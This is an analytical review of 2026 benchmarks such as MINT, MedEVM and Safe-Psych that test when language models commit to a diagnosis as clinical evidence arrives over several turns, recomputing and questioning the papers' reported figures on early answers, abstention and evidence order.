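GPT-5-mini's final answer was almost as accurate when the case was revealed over several turns as when it was given in full. But a person who acted on the model's first answer in the conversation would have had the wrong diagnosis in nearly one case in four, compared with about one in 22 for the full case. The pattern is the same for o4-mini and GPT-OSS-20B, so with these models the harm comes from acting on an early answer.

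Several weaker models never recovered. With the same evidence in the same order, MedGemma-1.5-4B finished at 32.4% when it saw the question first and at 57.0% when it saw the question last. Med42-70B scored about 11 points lower when it saw the question first. Keeping an early answer despite later evidence is the more familiar and more dangerous form of premature closure, and here it appears mainly in small models and in those adapted to medicine.

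Claude Sonnet 4.6 left 21.7% of cases unanswered, so it cannot have been right in 93.2% of all cases. The accuracy percentages in the table must cover only the cases with an answer. Across all 600 cases, Claude's final answer was right in about 73%, compared with about 94% for GPT-5-mini. MedGemma-27B's accuracy falls from 76.4% to about 38% when counted the same way. Seeing the question first also had a lasting harmful effect on Claude and MedGemma, which left some cases without a diagnosis.

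The format may account for some of those missing diagnoses. The question-first instructions don't identify the last message, so a model that hasn't answered when the case ends may have been holding off for more evidence. Models in MINT also can't ask whether there is anything else, as a person in a conversation could.

The question-last column shows how much accuracy models lose when they receive a case in pieces but do not have to decide when to answer. The average loss across all models and datasets was 4.1 points. On MedQA, the three commercial models lost at most three points, while MedGemma-1.5-4B and Med42-8B lost 10 or more. Reading a case over several turns therefore reduces accuracy only modestly by itself, at least for the stronger models and with cases of this length.

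The question-first and question-last tests differ in their instructions and in when the answer options appear, although Fang and colleagues describe them as differing only in when the question appears. The question-first instructions ask the model to judge whether it has enough information, while the question-last instructions tell it to wait at every turn that contains only clinical facts. In the question-first test, the model also sees four or five candidate diagnoses before it reads any of the evidence. The improvement with the question last comes from all these differences together, so it doesn't show that any model had become better at judging when to wait.

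### How early the models answered

According to the abstract, models committed over 55% of their answers within the first two turns. In the body of the paper, the figure is 55.3% and appears with GPT-5-mini's results for conversations of 4, 8, 12 and 16 turns. This figure cannot describe every model, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 first answered at turn 6.5 on average in nine-turn cases. The first two turns also make up different shares of these conversations, from half of a four-turn case to an eighth of a 16-turn case.

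Fang and colleagues add that 18.5% of "these initial answers" were wrong, and conclude that errors cluster in the early turns. The figure is ambiguous. If it is the share of early answers that were wrong, the early answers were no worse than GPT-5-mini's first answers in general, about 23% of which were wrong across the five datasets. If it is the share of all first answers that were both early and wrong, then about a third of the early answers were wrong, and the conclusion holds.

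Some models answered before they had any evidence. Med42-70B picked an option in 99.9% of cases after seeing only the question and the options, compared with 5.9% for GPT-5-mini and 3.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. As MediQ also found, answer options alone can lift a model's accuracy well above chance, which may be why Med42-70B's first answers were right in 38.5% of MedQA cases.

This guessing also accounts for the paper's largest improvement. According to the abstract, asking the question later raised accuracy at the first answer by up to 62.6%. That figure is the percentage-point difference between 29.3% and 91.9% for Med42-70B on one of the two sets of skin cases. The model had been guessing before it read the case, and the question-last test gave it the case first. On the same cases, accuracy rose by 15.2 points for GPT-5-mini and 5.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

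Fang and colleagues also report that models that wait longer to answer lose less accuracy between the full case and the first answer. In nine-turn cases, Claude first answered at turn 6.5 on average and lost 6.4 points, while GPT-5-mini first answered at turn 3.7 and lost 15.7. But Claude never answered 22.0% of those cases, and its score excludes them. If the excluded cases tended to be harder, leaving them out would make Claude look more accurate. With unanswered cases counted as wrong, GPT-5-mini's first answer was right in about 79% of the nine-turn cases and Claude's in about 70%.

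Neither way of counting is right for every purpose. Giving no diagnosis is better than giving a wrong one if a doctor takes over, but worse if the patient concludes that nothing is the matter. The same trade-off appears in psychiatry. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a later test of models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, reports that the models made most diagnoses before they had enough evidence. Telling them that they could abstain reduced these early diagnoses but caused them to miss many diagnoses.

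MINT provides little evidence for its stronger claim that prompting alone cannot reliably suppress early answers. The question-first test used only one prompt, which allowed the model to answer whenever it judged the information sufficient. Other instructions might work better, such as requiring the model to state what could still change its answer.

Splitting a case into more pieces made little difference, as in Laban and colleagues' smaller experiment. On MedQA, first answers were right in 80.7% of cases with four turns and 77.5% with 16. When the question came last, accuracy was 96.5% with four turns and 95.8% with 16.

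### How often answers changed

In 20.0% of the MedQA cases, GPT-5-mini's first answer was wrong and its final answer was right. The reverse happened in 1.7%. The 18.3-point difference equals the rise from 76.5% to 94.8% in the earlier table. The model corrected about 85% of its wrong first answers and abandoned about 2% of its right ones.

Weaker models behaved very differently from one another, but they mostly failed to revise in the right direction. MedGemma-1.5-4B corrected only about 3% of its wrong first answers, because it rarely changed an answer at all. OLMo-2-7B changed its answer in 93.0% of cases, but moved from right to wrong (19.2%) slightly more often than from wrong to right (17.6%). Qwen2.5-3B changed about 44% of its right answers.

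Fang and colleagues report that the commercial models corrected wrong answers at "up to 10.6×" the rate at which they abandoned right ones, but 10.6 is the average of seven ratios, which range from 4.65 to 23.17. The other eight combinations of commercial model and dataset have no ratio because the model never lost a right answer, which would mean dividing by zero. The highest ratio, for GPT-5-mini on MedMCQA, comes from about 24 corrections and one loss, so one more loss would have halved it. The finding that the commercial models gained more right answers than they lost is secure, but the exact multiple means little.

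The changes that the paper calls self-correction may not mean that a model noticed its own mistake, because each new turn in MINT also brings new evidence. A reader who applied Bayes' rule perfectly would also move towards the right diagnosis. The corrections do show that giving an early answer did not stop the commercial models from using later evidence.

This is more hopeful than what Laban and colleagues found on ordinary tasks, and the form of the replies may explain part of the difference. Their models could write at length, whereas MINT's instructions forbid explanation, so an earlier reply contains little more than an option and a confidence rating. If that is the reason, a chatbot that writes three paragraphs in favour of its first diagnosis may be less likely to revise it than the same model was in MINT. The experiment did not vary the length of replies, so this is a guess.

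### Moving the laboratory result

Fang and colleagues suspected that salient findings such as laboratory results lead models to answer too soon. They took the 249 MedQA cases that contain laboratory findings, presented each over 10 turns with the question first, and placed the laboratory result in turn 2, 5 or 10.

They also separated diseases whose diagnosis leans heavily on laboratory tests from those where it does so less. The first group includes endocrinology, infectious diseases, and blood diseases and cancer. The second includes dermatology, neurology and paediatrics. For GPT-5-mini, they report how often the first answer came at the same turn as the laboratory result:

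| Type of disease | Result at turn 2 | Result at turn 5 | Result at turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory-dependent | 88.0% (22 of 25) | 16.0% (4 of 25) | 8.0% (2 of 25) |
| Other | 45.5% (5 of 11) | 9.1% (1 of 11) | 9.1% (1 of 11) |
| All | 75.0% (27 of 36) | 13.9% (5 of 36) | 8.3% (3 of 36) |

The paper gives only percentages, so the counts in brackets are the smallest whole numbers that produce all nine. Twice as many cases would also fit, but only if every count were even. The paper describes the figure as covering "10-turn cases", which probably means those that already had 10 turns after the original split. The experiment's most striking result therefore appears to come from 36 of the 249 cases and from one model.

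The comparison between columns also exaggerates the effect. A model gives its first answer once, so a result at turn 10 can trigger a first answer only in cases that are still open. Suppose GPT-5-mini had already answered 33 of the 36 cases before turn 10. Even if the laboratory result then triggered an answer in every remaining case, the share would be 3 of 36, or 8.3%. A fairer measure would be the share of still-unanswered cases that get an answer at the turn when the result arrives.

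A comparison with other kinds of evidence at turn 2 would also help. In the nine-turn cases, GPT-5-mini usually committed to an answer after two or three evidence items, so some of the 27 cases would probably have had an answer at turn 2 whatever that item contained. Still, 88% is a high share for so early a turn, and an early laboratory result probably brings the first answer forward.

This matters only if the earlier answers are worse. The next table gives the percentage accuracy over the 249 cases with the laboratory result placed early, in the middle and late.

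| Model | First answer (early / middle / late) | Final answer (early / middle / late) | Question last (early / middle / late) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.8 / 77.6 / 77.1 | 95.1 / 94.3 / 96.8 | 96.3 / 95.9 / 95.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5 / 75.6 / 69.1 | 80.9 / 78.5 / 71.1 | 93.5 / 90.2 / 92.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.2 / 49.8 / 50.2 | 58.2 / 56.2 / 53.4 | 59.0 / 59.4 / 58.6 |
| MedGemma-27B | 58.2 / 61.9 / 59.0 | 64.7 / 66.7 / 64.7 | 77.1 / 77.5 / 79.9 |

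GPT-5-mini's first answers were equally accurate overall wherever the laboratory result appeared, although their timing had shifted sharply in the smaller sample.

The abstract nevertheless states that reserving salient evidence for later turns prevents a "catastrophic accuracy drop of up to 23.3%". The figure matches only one comparison in these results. When the laboratory result came late, 69.08% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's first answers were right if the question came first, and 92.37% if it came last. The laboratory result was late in both cases, so the 23.3-point difference measures the effect of moving the question. If placing the result late protected the first answer, Claude's first answers should have been most accurate with late placement, but they were least accurate.

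Part of the 23.3-point gap also comes from counting unanswered cases as wrong, which MINT does here but not in its main MedQA results. Claude's late-placement percentages correspond to 172, 177 and 230 right answers out of 249 cases, but the model left 32 cases unanswered in the question-first test. Among the cases it did answer, its first answer was right about 79% of the time in that test and about 93% with the question last, so the gap shrinks from 23 points to about 14.

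Claude's final answers were right in 80.9% of cases when the result came early and 71.1% when it came late, which is evidence against the paper's advice. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large in a sample of this size. More than half of the difference comes from cases that Claude left unanswered, which rose from 7.2% to 12.9%. But even among the answered cases, accuracy was about 87% with the result early and 82% with it late. One possible reason is that a late result arrives in the last message. A model that is waiting for more information before answering receives none after that, and a model that has already answered has only one turn to reconsider.

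Qwen3-4B's final answers also got slightly worse when the laboratory result came late, MedGemma-27B's did not change, and GPT-5-mini's got slightly better. With the question last, no model's accuracy varied by more than about three points. Apart from Claude's question-first result, any effect of order on the final diagnosis is small and inconsistent across these four models.

The breakdown by specialty, which covers all 249 cases, gives some support to the idea of a lure. In dermatology, neurology and paediatrics together, the percentages imply that GPT-5-mini's first answer was right in 20 of 31 cases when the laboratory result came early, 23 when it came in the middle and 26 when it came late. We would expect this pattern if an early laboratory result misleads a model about diseases in which it is not the central clue. Claude's counts were 17, 20 and 20, but Qwen3-4B's barely changed and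 MedGemma-27B did equally well with early and late results. In obstetrics and gynaecology, GPT-5-mini did worse with late results, getting 11 of 23 cases right compared with 15 when the result came early. With samples this small and so many specialties to compare, differences of this size will sometimes appear by chance.

In the three laboratory-dependent specialties, GPT-5-mini answered 71, 72 and 71 of 88 cases correctly. If the early laboratory result also led the model to answer sooner in these cases, it reached the same accuracy with less evidence.

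Fang and colleagues also measured how quickly GPT-5-mini corrected its wrong answers. In laboratory-dependent diseases, 77.8% of corrections came one turn after the wrong answer when the laboratory result appeared early, and 80.0% did when it appeared in the middle. Corrections were more spread out when the result appeared late. The two percentages could represent as few as seven of nine corrections and four of five.

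### Withholding the question in practice

Fang and colleagues recommend asking the diagnostic question late and holding back salient evidence until later turns, which they call "clinically actionable guidance". Their results do not support the second recommendation. The results strongly support the first within the experiment, but Fang and colleagues describe it in their list of limitations as "primarily an analytic control, not a realistic deployment protocol".

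The control works because the experimenter knows which message completes the case. In an ordinary conversation nobody knows this, and the person seeking help usually starts by asking what is wrong. A system could hide that question from the model until the history seemed complete, but it would then have to judge when that was, and the question-last test removes the need for that judgement. Delaying a laboratory result is even harder to justify, because a dangerously high potassium level, for example, requires immediate action.

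MINT also does not mark the turn at which the evidence becomes sufficient. The evidence may justify an answer at turn 3 in some cases but not in others, and the first-answer score measures only whether the answer was right. An early mistake carries no fixed penalty either, because the model can always revise it, whereas in *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) a premature answer ends the case.

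Fang and colleagues list two other limits. The cases are exam questions cut into pieces, not real consultations, and early commitment may not be the only cause of the losses. Models may also lose track of earlier facts, drift from their instructions or react to the wording of the prompt.

All MINT questions are also multiple choice. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reused the cases without answer options, and GPT-5-mini's accuracy on MedQA after all the evidence was 75.0%, compared with 94.4% with the options. The near-complete recovery in final answers may therefore depend partly on the correct diagnosis being listed from the first message.

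## MedEVM: whether models wait until the evidence is sufficient

Unlike MINT, the September 2026 benchmark MedEVM marks the turn in each of its 1,050 cases at which the evidence justifies an answer, and it ends a case at the model's first answer. An early mistake is therefore final, as it would be for a patient who closes the chat after the first plausible explanation.

The cases come from published case reports, which doctors usually write about unusual or instructive patients. MedEVM splits each report into about 26 evidence items and keeps them in the report's order. The model starts with a list of ten candidate diagnoses, and after each item it must either wait or choose one. It is instructed to wait until the evidence singles out one candidate, then answer immediately. If it is still waiting after the last item, the case counts as unanswered. As in MINT, the messages don't indicate which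 item is last.

### The sufficiency point

The sufficiency point is the first turn at which the evidence so far rules out every candidate diagnosis but one. In one MedEVM case, a 56-year-old man has slowly lost hearing in his right ear. The first eight items include old ear surgery, a dull and retracted eardrum, a hearing test, and a clay-like substance that surgeons found behind the eardrum. The ninth item reports branching fungal threads under the microscope. That leaves a fungus ball in the middle ear as the only candidate, so the sufficiency point is turn 9.

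The researchers write t* for the sufficiency point and τ for the turn at which the model answers, with τ = ∞ if it never does. Each case then has one of four outcomes:

- τ < t*: the model answered too early.
- τ = t*: the model answered on time.
- t* < τ < ∞: the model waited too long and then answered.
- τ = ∞: the model never answered.

The rate of early answering over N cases is

R(early) = (1/N) × Σ 1[τ < t*]

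where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The other three rates have the same form, and the four add up to 1. None of them depends on whether the diagnosis was right, so a lucky guess at turn 2 still counts as too early.

Language models chose the sufficiency points. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each marked the earliest item at which the evidence was sufficient, and the researchers kept only the cases on which all three agreed. A fourth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, then had to confirm the choice three times. Five graduate researchers with medical backgrounds checked 200 randomly selected cases and, by majority vote, judged 94% accurately annotated. When these reviewers marked the point themselves, their choices for the same case typically differed by about one turn (the average standard deviation was 0.84). The points are therefore reasonably consistent,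 but practising specialists did not set them, and the sample checked by people was less than a fifth the size of the benchmark.

The sufficiency point comes late, at turn 21.3 on average. This is partly by design, because MedEVM includes only reports with advanced confirmatory tests and excludes questions that strong models could answer from superficial cues. In everyday practice, where most illnesses are common ones, a safe answer may be possible much sooner. MedEVM also defines sufficiency more strictly than a clinician would, so someone who reasonably stops at a probability of 80% or 90% would often be counted as answering too early.

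### Answering too early and never answering

The table gives the outcomes for nine models with extended reasoning switched off, in percent of all cases.

| Model | Too early | On time | Too late | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.6 | 17.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.3 | 37.0 | 9.6 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 49.7 | 38.3 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 41.0 | 42.7 | 6.4 | 9.9 |
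| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.6 | 45.6 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.6 | 27.0 | 11.0 | 37.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 15.8 | 43.7 | 6.8 | 33.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 17.0 | 44.3 | 7.9 | 30.9 |

The smallest model almost always answered too early and the Kimi models seldom did, but size alone does not explain the differences. Qwen3-235B answered early more often than Qwen3-32B, which has about a seventh as many parameters. The models that were least likely to answer early also left the most cases unanswered.

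Allowing for an error of two turns in the sufficiency point lowers the share of early answers, for example from 36.6% to 21.0% for Qwen3.8-27B, but Qwen3-8B's share is still 96.0%. The accuracy of the early answers is a better test of whether the strict definition exaggerates the problem. Between 10.4% (Qwen3-8B) and 47.1% (Qwen3.8-27B) of them were correct, whereas most would have been if the models had stopped when they were justifiably 80% or 90% confident. With ten candidates, a random guess is right 10% of the time, so Qwen3-8B's early answers were about as accurate as random guesses.

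With extended reasoning switched on, the seven models tested answered too early more often, in 94.1% to 99.7% of cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate of early answers rose from 24.6% to 97.3%, while the accuracy of the answers it gave fell from 70.5% to 28.5%. Accuracy fell for every model except Qwen3-8B, whose accuracy was already low. The instructions may have contributed. They describe the task as "not a real clinical workup" and call for an answer once the model can exclude the alternatives, and long reasoning may lead a model to exclude them on too little evidence. This is only a guess, and the effect may not carry over to other instructions.

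Claude Opus 4.8, by contrast, failed mostly by not answering. The researchers tested it without their verification system, as a baseline, and it answered early in only 11.3% of cases but left 59.8% unanswered. With unanswered cases counted as wrong, its accuracy was 34.2%, the lowest of the five models in that comparison.

Much of this failure seems to come from the format of the conversation, so the 59.8% is a poor measure of Claude's medical caution. In a check on 200 cases, the researchers showed the models all the patient evidence but only their two most recent actions. Claude's unanswered cases fell from 56.0% to 36.0%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 39.5% to 1.0%. Seeing a long record of waiting apparently made the models more likely to keep waiting. When the researchers also changed the reply format and the way the program tracked the case, without adding any medical knowledge or checks,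 Claude left 12.5% unanswered and its accuracy doubled to 75.0%.

Timing also varied between runs of the same model. In the main experiment, Kimi-K2.6 answered 17.0% of cases early and left 30.9% unanswered. In the baseline for the verification system, it answered 49.6% early and left 5.3% unanswered. The rate of early answering depends on the setup as well as the model, so small differences between models mean little.

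In a different test, Qwen3.8-27B may have waited too long. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) gave three models 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the evidence from 50 synthetic cases. At each level, the model could diagnose, ask for one more item, or hand the case to a clinician. Even with all the evidence, Qwen3.8-27B asked for more in half of the cases, compared with 6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 2% for GPT-5.6 Terra. These requests are not clearly errors, because the models had no indication that the evidence was complete and the cases carry no label for when a diagnosis is justified. But in 137 of the 200 combinations of case and evidence level, at least two models chose different actions given the same evidence.

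*Seeing Is Not Acting* (2026) scores the decision to stop as a choice among four options in cases that develop over time. Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.7-Max each chose correctly about 72% of the time. A model could make the right choice and still do badly at listing the unresolved clinical questions.

### Whether the models lacked knowledge

A model that answers too early may not know enough medicine to see that other diagnoses are still possible, or it may know enough and answer anyway. To distinguish these explanations, MedEVM measured which diagnosis a model favoured at each turn, including turns when it chose to wait.

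The researchers copied the conversation and wrote the start of the model's reply, stopping just before the letter of a diagnosis. They then read the probability the model gave each of the ten letters and rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1. If the letter C had a probability of 0.24 and all ten letters together had 0.60, the model's belief in diagnosis C was 0.40. Nothing from the copy went back into the real conversation, so the measurement could not influence the case.

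Belief here means the answer the model would give if it had to answer. This measure suits extended reasoning less well, because it is taken after the model has reasoned. If the model has already settled on a diagnosis in its reasoning, it is nearly certain to give the matching letter, whatever the evidence. This may be why the Qwen models appeared almost completely confident with reasoning on, although most of their answers were wrong.

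For cases that a model had answered too early, the researchers then showed it the evidence up to the sufficiency point in a new conversation. Depending on the model, the correct diagnosis now ranked first in 49.2% to 78.4% of the cases it had originally got wrong. The item at the sufficiency point alone raised the average belief in the correct diagnosis by 25 to 33 percentage points. Models also sometimes kept waiting when the evidence was sufficient and they already favoured the correct diagnosis.

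MedEVM concludes that a lack of knowledge is not the main problem. The results support this for most of the models, with two qualifications. Between a fifth and a half of the early wrong answers were still wrong once the evidence was sufficient, so knowledge or reasoning still matters substantially. The models also only had to recognise the diagnosis in a list of ten, often just after seeing a test result that almost identified it. MINT's cases became much harder for GPT-5-mini without such a list, and MedEVM's probably would too.

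### The same evidence in a different order

In the reordering experiment, the researchers shuffled the evidence before the sufficiency point in up to four ways per case and left the rest in place. A model that reached the sufficiency point had therefore seen the same facts in either order. Depending on the model, shuffling changed the outcome in 29.0% to 52.9% of comparisons, either by changing the diagnosis or because the model gave a diagnosis in only one of the two orders.

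Most of this could happen without the model misjudging any finding, because a model that stops early sees different evidence in each order, like the reader in the earlier example who stopped at 80%. When a model reached the sufficiency point in both orders, its beliefs in the two orders were very similar. On a scale from 0 for identical beliefs to 0.69 for completely different ones, the average difference was between 0.009 and 0.044 for eight of the models. (The ninth, Qwen3-8B, reached the sufficiency point too rarely to tell.) Even so, 6.2% to 20.6% of these cases ended differently in the two orders, because the model answered in one and kept waiting in the other, or later chose a different diagnosis.

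So the order of the evidence had a large effect on when the models stopped, but little effect on what they concluded from all of it. In physicians, by contrast, Bergus and colleagues found a recency effect that changed the conclusion.

Some of the changed outcomes reflect general instability. Reassigning the letters A to J among the same ten diagnoses changed 9.7% to 28.8% of outcomes. In the baseline runs for the verification system, the researchers also added a clinically irrelevant statement to the case, such as a remark about sunny weather. The table shows the percentage of outcomes that each change altered.

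| Model | Evidence reordered | Irrelevant statement added |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.5 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.4 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33.0 | 27.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 32.1 | 18.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.5 | 13.3 |

Order clearly affected Qwen3.8-27B far more than an irrelevant remark did. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the two effects are close enough that order may matter little more than the remark. The older models that Hager and colleagues tested were similarly sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

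The shuffles were random, so they cannot show whether a salient finding is worse early or late. An experiment with misleading findings comes closer to answering that question.

### Misleading findings

The researchers wrote extra findings that favoured a particular wrong diagnosis, each in a weak and a strong version. In the hearing-loss case, the added finding was a flat result on a pressure test of the eardrum, which suggests ordinary fluid behind it. The researchers used three language models to check that the original decisive item still settled each case, then selected 318 of the passing cases by hand. They inserted the extra finding early in the case, just before the decisive item, or just after it.

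When the misleading finding came early, the strong version lowered accuracy more than the weak version did, by 1.0 points for Qwen3-8B and up to 26.7 points for Qwen3.6-27B. The difference was small for Qwen3-8B mainly because it had usually answered before the finding could affect its answer. For the other eight models, the strong version raised the share of answers naming the wrong diagnosis it favoured by 21.7 to 35.0 points. These figures compare strong with weak misleading evidence, so they do not measure the full effect of adding a misleading finding to a case without one.

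The finding does favour the wrong diagnosis, so a reader who applied Bayes' rule would also be drawn to it for a while. The models erred by stopping at that point and by remaining drawn to it after the decisive evidence had arrived. Once they had seen all the evidence, their belief in the wrong diagnosis was still 4.4 to 12.5 points higher after the strong version than after the weak one.

Errors are harder to excuse when the added finding comes after the decisive item. In one case, dye injected into a woman's womb had already appeared in her bowel, which revealed an abnormal passage between a fallopian tube and the intestine. The added finding was an inflamed cervix, which she may well have had too, but which cannot explain the dye. Across all such cases, the models ranked the correct diagnosis first 3.9 to 17.9 points less often after the strong version.

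The misleading finding had a somewhat larger immediate effect when it came late. The typical model's belief in the wrong diagnosis rose more for the strong version, by 20 points when the finding came early and by 26 points when it came just after the decisive item. This resembles a recency effect, but the models had seen different evidence at the two positions, so position may not be the cause. An early misleading finding can still do more harm to the final diagnosis, because a model that acts on it never sees the later evidence that would correct it.

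### Blocking early answers

Early answers were often wrong, but this could be because models answer early in the cases they find hardest. To test whether waiting would have helped, MedEVM reran every case that a model had answered too early and replaced each attempted answer before the sufficiency point with a wait. It left the blocked answers out of the conversation. From the sufficiency point onward, the model could answer or keep waiting, and it was not told that anything had changed.

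| Model | Cases answered early | Accuracy, original (%) | Accuracy, early answers blocked (%) | Gain over all 1,050 cases (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,041 | 10.4 | 55.6 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 825 | 19.4 | 67.8 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 371 | 32.6 | 62.3 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 522 | 32.6 | 76.2 | 21.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 431 | 43.2 | 81.4 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 384 | 47.1 | 82.8 | 13.0 |
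| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 258 | 37.2 | 69.4 | 7.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 166 | 45.8 | 79.5 | 5.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 178 | 45.5 | 77.0 | 5.3 |

Among the affected cases, accuracy rose by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points. In 1.9% to 6.2% of these cases, the models gave a correct diagnosis without the block but not with it, sometimes because they never answered. Each model was tested on the same cases with and without the block, so the gain is good evidence that stopping early caused many of the errors. The overall gain was small for the two Kimi models, whose bigger problem was leaving about one in three cases unanswered.

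No deployed system could use this block, because it depends on knowing in advance which item will settle the case. That knowledge lets the block stop the model from answering too soon and allow an answer on the turn when the decisive item arrives. A rule such as "wait for ten items" would not reliably do either. Leaving out the blocked answers may also have helped, since a real chatbot's earlier guesses stay in the conversation and can influence what it writes next.

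A realistic rule has to estimate from the evidence so far whether stopping is safe. Wu and Rus (2026), in *Safe to Stop?*, trained such a rule on the records of emergency patients with abdominal pain. A small language model proposed diagnoses and tests, and a separate program estimated the chance that the model's current diagnosis was wrong. If that chance was low enough, the program accepted the diagnosis. Otherwise, it continued or handed the patient to a clinician. The combined system diagnosed 78.8% of 367 patients, and 16.9% of those diagnoses were wrong. When the language model decided when to stop, it diagnosed every patient, and 30.8% of the diagnoses were wrong. *Safe to Stop?* calls the result exploratory because the researchers had already seen these patients' diagnoses during earlier development. The rule also met its targets in only 6 of 20 repeated splits of the development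 data.

More evidence did not always help in that experiment. The model was wrong in 28.3% of patients when it had only the history of the illness and in 34.3% after the full set of tests. Similarly, one of the models Hager and colleagues tested diagnosed pancreatitis better from part of the record than from the whole record. MedEVM's cases all build up to a finding that settles the diagnosis, so waiting is bound to look better there than with ordinary hospital records, where test results may be missing or inconclusive.

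### Comparing models with clinicians

MedEVM's standard for when to answer comes from language models, whereas psychiatrists set the standard for Safe-Psych, the psychiatric benchmark introduced in *Ask Before You Diagnose*. Safe-Psych consists of 1,048 notes from one Romanian hospital, translated into English and divided into up to five sections: presenting symptoms, psychiatric history, psychiatric examination, psychological tests, and other relevant diagnoses. Two psychiatrists read each note, decided whether it supported a diagnosis and, if so, marked the first section at which it did. They agreed on whether a diagnosis was possible in 90.4% of cases, and a senior colleague settled the rest. When both thought a diagnosis was possible, they agreed on the section in 94.1% of cases.

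The model receives one more section of the case at each step and replies in its own words. GPT-5.4 then classifies the reply as a diagnosis, a request for specific information, or an abstention. The case ends when the model gives a diagnosis. If it requests information, it receives the next section.

The researchers first used a neutral prompt, which asks for a diagnosis at every step. When only the presenting symptoms were available and the psychiatrists wanted more information, Claude Opus 4.6 asked for it in more than half of cases, GPT-5.4 in about a quarter, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in fewer than a tenth. The models that gave a diagnosis were following instructions. Waiting may be right, but it means overriding the prompt, which is a lot to expect by default.

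A fairer test gave the models the complete note and told them to abstain if it was insufficient. GPT-5.4 still diagnosed 70% of the cases that the psychiatrists considered undiagnosable, and abstained in 14% of those they considered diagnosable. Mistral-3.1-24B diagnosed only 24% of the undiagnosable cases but abstained in 58% of the diagnosable ones. The psychiatrists considered only about 9% of the notes insufficient, so the 70% and 24% figures are each based on roughly a hundred cases.

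Longer reasoning did not have the large effect seen in MedEVM. Gemini 2.5 Flash diagnosed 24.2% of cases with insufficient evidence when it had no reasoning allowance, 18.9% when it had 128 tokens (word fragments), and 23.2% when it had 2,048. It still abstained in about 70% of cases with sufficient evidence.

Diagnoses that came on time were more accurate than early ones, but this comparison, unlike MedEVM's block, does not hold the cases constant. The psychiatrists read the whole note before marking the section where the evidence became sufficient, so they never had to decide whether to stop. Hindsight may also have made the early sections look more conclusive than they would on a first reading. If so, Safe-Psych understates how often the models diagnosed too early.

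*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested when both clinicians and language models decide in emergency triage. Three clinicians were shown 50 simulated conversations between a nurse and a patient, in five instalments. After each one, they could rate the urgency on a five-level scale or wait for more of the conversation. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, did the same. Most models gave a rating after a quarter or half of the conversation that followed the opening complaint, and the clinicians generally waited longer.

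The clinicians were also far more accurate than the models. Their agreement with the recorded urgency was 0.89 to 0.94, compared with 0.30 for the best model, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The measure penalises large misses more than small ones.

Waiting would probably not have closed this gap. When the researchers required a rating at every instalment of 425 conversations, the best model scored 0.47 after the opening complaint and 0.46 at the end, and none of the six improved by more than 0.02. Yet all six scored between 0.59 and 0.70 when they received the complete written record instead of the conversation. Most triage decisions require a model to combine many small facts, whereas a biopsy settles a MedEVM case, and these models combined facts poorly in conversation.

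Tests by Srirag and colleagues suggest that the position of the opening complaint matters little, although the researchers describe the problem as anchoring on it. When they moved the complaint to the end of the conversation, each model's final agreement returned to about its usual level. Shuffling the turns changed the final agreement by less than 0.03 for every model, though changes in individual ratings could have cancelled out. The models relied heavily on the complaint wherever it came. They also under-triaged patients in the most urgent category at every instalment, even once they had the whole conversation.

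## Tests in which the model must choose what to ask

In MINT and MedEVM, the model receives the next piece of evidence whatever it does, but in a clinic, a finding that nobody asks about may never come up. CRAFT-MD and MediQ showed that models lose accuracy when they have to ask for the facts, but neither showed which facts a model should have asked for. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) compared the evidence a model requested with the evidence the same model considered most useful after reading the whole case.

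### Asking in advance and choosing in hindsight

Ling began with 320 cases: 140 exam-style cases, 80 skin cases and 100 from the diagnostic benchmark DiagnosisArena. Given the full case, the main model made the right open-ended diagnosis in 190. Ling dropped six of these after quality checks and three more for having too few evidence items, which left 181. The main results therefore cover only cases that the model had already solved once, and its accuracy on an ordinary mix of cases would be lower.

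In the foresight condition, the model sees the opening complaint and makes one request at a time, such as a question about the history or an order for a scan. A program searches the case for a match and releases at most one item. In the hindsight condition, the model reads every item in the case and ranks the six most useful for reaching a diagnosis. It does not see the correct diagnosis, though it can often infer it from the evidence.

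After each request, or each item from the ranked list, a new call to the model produces a diagnosis from the opening complaint and the items revealed so far. The call does not include earlier diagnoses, so a poor result cannot be due to the model sticking to its first answer. The table shows the percentage of the 181 cases diagnosed correctly.

| Requests made or items shown | Foresight | Hindsight |
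|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.8 | 55.8 |
| 3 | 33.1 | 73.5 |
| 6 | 42.0 | 75.7 |
| 12 | 52.5 | 77.3 |

After three steps, the model was right only in hindsight in 78 cases and only in foresight in five. The last row is less certain than the others because Ling states in an appendix that the 181-case experiment ended at six requests. For the 140 cases with at least 12 items, the appendix gives twelve-request results of 47.9% in foresight and 77.1% in hindsight. Both results show a large gap after twelve requests.

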